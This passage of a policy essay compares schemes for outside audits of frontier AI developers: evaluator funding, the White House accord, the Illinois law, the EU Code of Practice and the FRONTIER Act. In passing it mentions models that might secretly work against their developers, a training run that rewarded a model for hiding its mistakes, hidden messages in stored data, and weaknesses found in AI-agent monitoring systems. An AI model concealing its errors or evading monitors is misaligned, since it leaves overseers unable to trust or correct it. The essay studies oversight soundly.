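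Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, replied to such concerns in general terms, telling Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust what they report. That is true, but Moody's could have said the same about its ratings, so the reply does not resolve the concerns. Anthropic has acknowledged that the standards for funding are not settled, and it was discussing pilots in which non-profits would use their own money. Its choice of METR is more reassuring, because METR takes no fee and had publicly criticised the company that May.

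### The evaluators' dependence on insiders

Even with good terms, evaluators need employees who will tell them where to look. During the Hugging Face investigation, nine OpenAI researchers talked to the evaluators in some depth. An OpenAI employee, possibly one of the nine, also helped check nearly 19 million stored entries missing from the evaluators' own data for hidden messages. At Anthropic, an employee proposed that METR test the company's systems for monitoring its AI agents. METR and Redwood have since found previously unknown weaknesses in such systems at both Anthropic and OpenAI.

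Employees may stop helping evaluators if they think they could lose their jobs for it. After OpenAI dismissed Korbak and Mikita Balesni in October, Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones for messages to outsiders, CNBC reported. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, that fear deprives evaluators of information, so protecting safety staff from removal would also help outside evaluators. The day before Anthropic published its terms, METR asked AI companies to let evaluators interview staff in private.

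Evaluators may also need the company's help to publish what employees tell them. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. Under its agreement, Apollo will place six people at OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models could secretly work against their developers, and will publish two reports. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised.

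OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but it cannot request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish something it learned only from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a training run had accidentally rewarded a model for hiding its mistakes, Apollo would have to find the records of that run or ask OpenAI to confirm the story. This rule protects OpenAI from rumours. If OpenAI refused to confirm the story, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limits its conclusions, but the public would not learn what the engineer had said.

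## Audits under the White House accord and in law

Anthropic and OpenAI wrote their own terms for outside evaluators and could later withdraw them. A promise to a government makes withdrawal more embarrassing, and a statute can make it illegal. Neither necessarily makes the evaluator more independent, because the company may still choose it, pay it and edit its report.

### The White House accord

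On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's new name for AI. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its four layers of control:

- The company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour during training and deployment. It looks for dangers such as help with chemical weapons, and for models that break into other systems.
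- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work as intended.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from the other three layers and ensures that the company acts on them.

The fourth layer is good because it lets both sets of auditors reach the directors without going through the managers they are checking.

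The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* points out that it contains no penalties, no government certification and no agency to supervise compliance. Kumari's *US AI accord* notes that it also doesn't establish a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. Each company can pick its own auditor and will presumably pay it. The accord doesn't require anyone to publish the auditor's findings or send them to the government. If an auditor discovered that a company's monitoring had failed, the board committee would know, but the public might never find out.

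On 3 December the administration's AI task force met the companies and agreed on a timetable (CNA, 2026). By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will put the controls in place. Minimum standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet by then to review compliance.

Under this timetable, auditors start work a month before the minimum standards are due. Early auditors could help to improve the standards, but they would be advising the companies that had just hired them. Four weeks is also a short time to find an auditor when there are so few. A company in a hurry may well turn to a large consulting firm it already works with, as Anthropic did with Accenture.

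Like the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, the accord has no effective sanctions. But the government has some informal power over these companies. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a Senate bill that would require approval before an advanced model is released, and argues that it would in effect formalise what the administration already does. A company that ignored the accord might find it harder to release its next model. That pressure depends on what the administration wants at the time, and Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that the administration has called the whole approach "self-policing".

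### The Illinois audit law

Illinois Governor J.B. Pritzker signed a law on 6 July 2026 that requires outside audits. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that the similar laws in California and New York do not require them. The audit rule in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies to developers that had revenue above $500 million in the previous year and have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. From 1 January 2028 they must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and hire a third party every year to check that they have complied with the Act.

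The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. These conditions prevent the most obvious conflicts of interest, but the auditor may still want the developer to hire it again.

Access is much better protected. The auditor must receive everything reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of the company's published documents. The company may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking.

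The publication rules are weaker. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The company decides what to redact to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and must describe what kind of material it removed and why. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general also receive the redacted version, so the attorney general, who alone can enforce the Act, may have to go to court to see the evidence behind a finding. The Act gives the auditor no right to publish separately, whereas METR may at least say publicly whether it thinks Anthropic's redactions were justified.

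The audit is also limited in scope. The Act lists ten subjects that a framework must cover but lets the company set its own danger thresholds. A company could therefore pass by following a framework whose thresholds are so high that no model would ever reach them. Outside certification of chemical companies' management systems had the same weakness. However, the Illinois auditor must assess the company's internal controls in detail, including how it has empowered the senior staff responsible for them. A good auditor could use this requirement to report that a safety officer lacks real authority despite an impressive title.

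The Act also forbids retaliation against safety staff who report a substantial danger or a violation to certain people, such as the attorney general, a federal authority or their own managers, but the auditor is not among them. The rule would not clearly protect a researcher like Tomek Korbak, whom OpenAI dismissed after he had dealt with METR, from retaliation for talking to an outside auditor.

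A company that skips the audit, hides its results or breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company at the revenue threshold, $3 million is 0.6% of annual revenue, and for the largest developers it is trivial.

According to My Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, some amendments to the bill addressed concerns from Anthropic, Republican senators, the state agency and Secure AI about auditors' qualifications, audit contents and the protection of proprietary information. Lawmakers also delayed the effective date from 2027 to 2028. These changes show that a company influenced the law, but they are not evidence of capture by Carpenter and Moss's standard. Rules on qualifications can improve audits, and the delay gives both auditors and companies another year to prepare.

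### The EU Code of Practice

The European Commission published its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but companies that sign can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which binds them whether or not they sign. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

That chapter requires outside evaluators, as well as the company's own staff, to test models that could pose risks on a large scale. The company doesn't need outside evaluators if the model is similar to another that has already proved safe enough. It is also excused if it searched early for a qualified evaluator, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found nobody, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. While evaluators are scarce, this second exception could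 excuse a company that did not try very hard to find one.

The terms for testing after release are more generous. A company must give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to its most capable models on the market, including the versions with the fewest safeguards and any written reasoning. The company selects the evaluators using criteria it must publish. It may not retaliate against them for publishing their findings if they follow certain rules, such as its policy on disclosing vulnerabilities, which can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days. This comes closer to a right to publish than anything in the Illinois Act.

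The penalties are also much larger. Under the AI Act's timetable, the Commission gained the power in August 2026 to fine these developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, that is as much as $1.5 billion, or 500 times the highest Illinois penalty for a single violation. The Commission can also restrict or withdraw a model. An unfavourable evaluation does not automatically trigger these measures, because the company first weighs the result in its own risk assessment.

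### The FRONTIER Act

In the United States, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced a federal audit bill on 23 July 2026. As introduced, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) contains two kinds of outside review:

- A compliance auditor checks each year whether a large developer has followed its own framework, much as in Illinois.
- For the very largest developers, an "independent verification organization" also judges whether the framework and the company's practices are good enough.

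The second review stops a company from passing just by following weak rules. It applies to developers that have had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years. The verifier must judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. This is very difficult, because it could mean comparing faster drug discovery with a small and uncertain chance of a pandemic.

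A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the verifiers. Applicants would have to show that they are independent of the AI industry, disclose their funding and submit a plan of their methods. The Under Secretary would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had approved turned out not to meet the standard. The verifier could keep its licence by showing that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out.

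This rule gives the verifier a strong reason to report problems. Suppose each client pays $1 million a year and the other numbers in the model of the overseer's choice stay the same. Future fees from one client are worth $9 million, so an honest report with an even chance of losing that client costs $4.5 million on average. A false report has a one in five chance of discovery. If the verifier then loses its licence, and with it all its clients, the expected cost is $1.8 million per client. An honest report therefore costs less than a false one for a verifier with three or more clients, but not for one with one or two. The rule may also encourage verifiers to list every conceivable flaw to protect themselves, which would make the serious ones harder to spot.

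Under the bill, the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions created an "imminent catastrophic risk", with civil or criminal penalties for disobedience, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). This would give an audit consequences that the accord lacks, but only at a late stage. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes licensed verifiers and supports the bill, wanted the government to be able to make companies close gaps earlier.

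The bill has not become law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November. Trahan has since revised the bill, and it now competes with two stricter proposals, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft. Hashim and colleagues report that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and that none would override stronger state laws. The bill's July version would have overridden some. Any bill that does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027 must be reintroduced in the next one. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) notes that the Democrats will control the next Congress.

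### How much an audit can establish

An audit can mean anything from a few weeks of testing to years of continuous inspection. *Frontier AI Auditing*, the January 2026 proposal whose lead author is Miles Brundage of AVERI, sets out four levels of assurance so that readers can tell the difference:

- At level 1, auditors test particular systems over a few weeks or months and mostly take the company's word for the rest. They can miss deliberate concealment. The estimated cost is $300,000 to $600,000.
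- At level 2, they spend months gathering direct evidence. They can detect carelessness, selective reporting of results and gaps between policy and practice, but not sophisticated fraud. This costs about $1 million or more.
- At level 3, several auditors have access to all the company's activities for years and can detect most concealment.
- At level 4, they could detect even small hidden training runs by a company determined to deceive them.

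Levels 3 and 4 might each cost several million dollars a year, and neither is feasible yet. The proposal recommends level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In Illinois, the penalty for a first violation is at most $1 million, so a company could skip a level 2 audit once and pay no more than the audit would have cost, apart from the damage to its reputation.

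The proposal goes further than the Illinois Act on auditor independence. It calls for more than a ban on result-based fees, including progress by the end of 2026 towards paying auditors in ways that do not depend on the companies they audit. At level 3, it requires auditors' pay to come from someone other than the audited company. Lead auditors should not directly own shares in the company they audit, and other team members should disclose any they hold.

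People who move between an AI company and an audit firm should also observe a cooling-off period. This would address the kind of job-seeking that helped KPMG obtain the PCAOB's inspection plans. But strict rules could exclude many of the few people who understand the technology, so the proposal would let recent employees work as subcontractors on narrow technical questions.

Limits on how much an audit firm can rely on one client are harder to apply. In other fields, a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of a firm's fees can count as a threat to its independence. A firm that worked only for six AI companies of equal size would get almost 17% of its fees from each. To stay within the 10% limit, it would need to earn at least 40% of its fees from other clients.

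Under the proposal, auditors should also assume the worst if a company refuses access to information without a good reason, as financial auditors may do. Companies could correct factual errors in a draft report, but their comments would be recorded and, where appropriate, included in the final report.

Several of the people who wrote the proposal work for organisations that could sell or carry out such audits, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions. Auditors stand to gain from compulsory audits, just as Stigler thought industries gain from regulation. That is a reason to examine the proposal carefully, though designing audits without consulting auditors wouldn't make sense.

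### The schemes compared

| Scheme | Who appoints the auditor | Who pays | What the auditor sees | Who may publish | What follows a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | The company | Unspecified; presumably the company | Unspecified | No duty to publish; reports go to a board committee | The committee ensures the company fixes it; no penalty |
| Illinois law | The company | The company; the fee cannot depend on the result | Everything reasonably necessary | The company, with redactions | The attorney general can seek up to $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
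| EU Code | The company, if it can find a qualified evaluator | Unspecified; access after release is free | Leading models, including versions with few safeguards | Evaluators, for tests after release | The company weighs it; the Commission can fine or restrict for breaches of the AI Act |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | The company hires the auditor; the government licenses verifiers | The company may pay the auditor; verifiers disclose their funding | "Sufficient access" in the June draft | Reports go to the Commerce Department; redaction rules to follow | Corrective action; suspension if the danger is imminent |
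| *Frontier AI Auditing* | The company, on standard terms | The company at first; someone else from level 3 | More at each level | The company publishes a summary that the auditor confirms is fair | Recommendations to the board and sometimes to regulators |

None of these schemes assigns auditors to companies at random, as the Gujarat experiment did. The FRONTIER Act comes closest to limiting the company's choice, because the government decides who may be a verifier. But under the June draft, each developer would still have hired its own verifier from the licensed group, according to the sponsors' summary quoted by Cybersecurity Dive. Fathom expects competition between verifiers to improve their methods. It might, but verifiers chosen by developers could also compete by being easy to satisfy.

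### Voluntary or compulsory audits

The strongest argument for voluntary schemes is speed. Companies that signed the accord in September are due to have auditors by the end of December, a year before the Illinois audit requirement begins. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act tomorrow, the government would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and the first compliance audits would not be due for a year, during which AI companies' models could change several times.

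A voluntary agreement can also draw on the companies' expertise. National Law Review observes that the companies have technical knowledge that regulators may lack, and that detailed rules on every safeguard could soon become obsolete. A voluntary agreement lets companies and auditors try out terms that a legislature can later copy, and the accord says it may make sense to turn its steps into law.

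Companies may also show more to an evaluator they trust than to one the law imposes on them. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that some critics objected to the "aggressive auditing regime and data-sharing requirements" in the June draft. A law can accommodate trade secrets, as the Illinois Act does by letting auditors read sensitive material on the company's premises, though the company then controls what everyone else can read.

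The main argument for making audits compulsory is that it stops companies from quitting them unnoticed. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* let any company leave without an announcement. Under the accord, a signatory could similarly replace a critical auditor with a friendlier one, or let the contract lapse, without having to tell the public. In Illinois, a missing report would itself be a violation, and anyone could notice it. A law also binds competitors, so a company that pays for a thorough audit does not fall behind one that refuses.

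Requiring an audit by law does not guarantee that it will have any effect. The Dodd-Frank Act forced banks to appoint risk officers, but they made no measurable difference to the banks' safety. An AI company that resents the Illinois law could hire the cheapest qualified auditor and define the job narrowly.

### Capture of the licensing body

Licensing moves some of the choice from the company to an official, whom the industry may then try to influence. The FRONTIER Act would put that official in the Commerce Department, whose job includes promoting American business. This would recreate the conflict that Congress tried to remove from nuclear regulation in 1974. The July text also lets the Under Secretary raise, but not lower, the thresholds that determine which models and developers the Act covers. The Under Secretary must cover every developer that poses a catastrophic risk, but a captured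 Under Secretary could interpret that requirement narrowly.

The licensing office could also be too weak to resist industry influence. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an essay on LessWrong, makes this criticism of the July bill, which would have the same office write the rules, judge applicants' technical plans and decide when to revoke a licence. If the office had too few experts, it would have to rely on the companies and verifiers it was supposed to control. Established verifiers might then persuade it to set requirements that new competitors could not meet.

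Politicians may distort licensing for reasons unrelated to the companies' profits. Eastland reports in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that administration officials distrusted many likely evaluators because of their ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters generally favour slower AI development. David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, called outside assessments "pseudoscience". An official with that view could refuse licences to the most experienced evaluators, and an official who shared the evaluators' outlook might overlook their biases.

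*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a separate non-profit, modelled on the PCAOB, to oversee the auditors. This would make licensing somewhat more independent of the Commerce Department, although the PCAOB's budget and membership depend on whoever runs the SEC.

Keeping state audits alongside federal ones may offer better protection. The Illinois Act lets a company comply with a federal law instead, but only if the state's emergency management agency has designated that law and the law's audit requirements are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. If Congress later weakened those requirements below the Illinois standard, the agency would have to update its guidance. A company that wanted to escape a serious audit would then have to influence officials in both Washington and Illinois.
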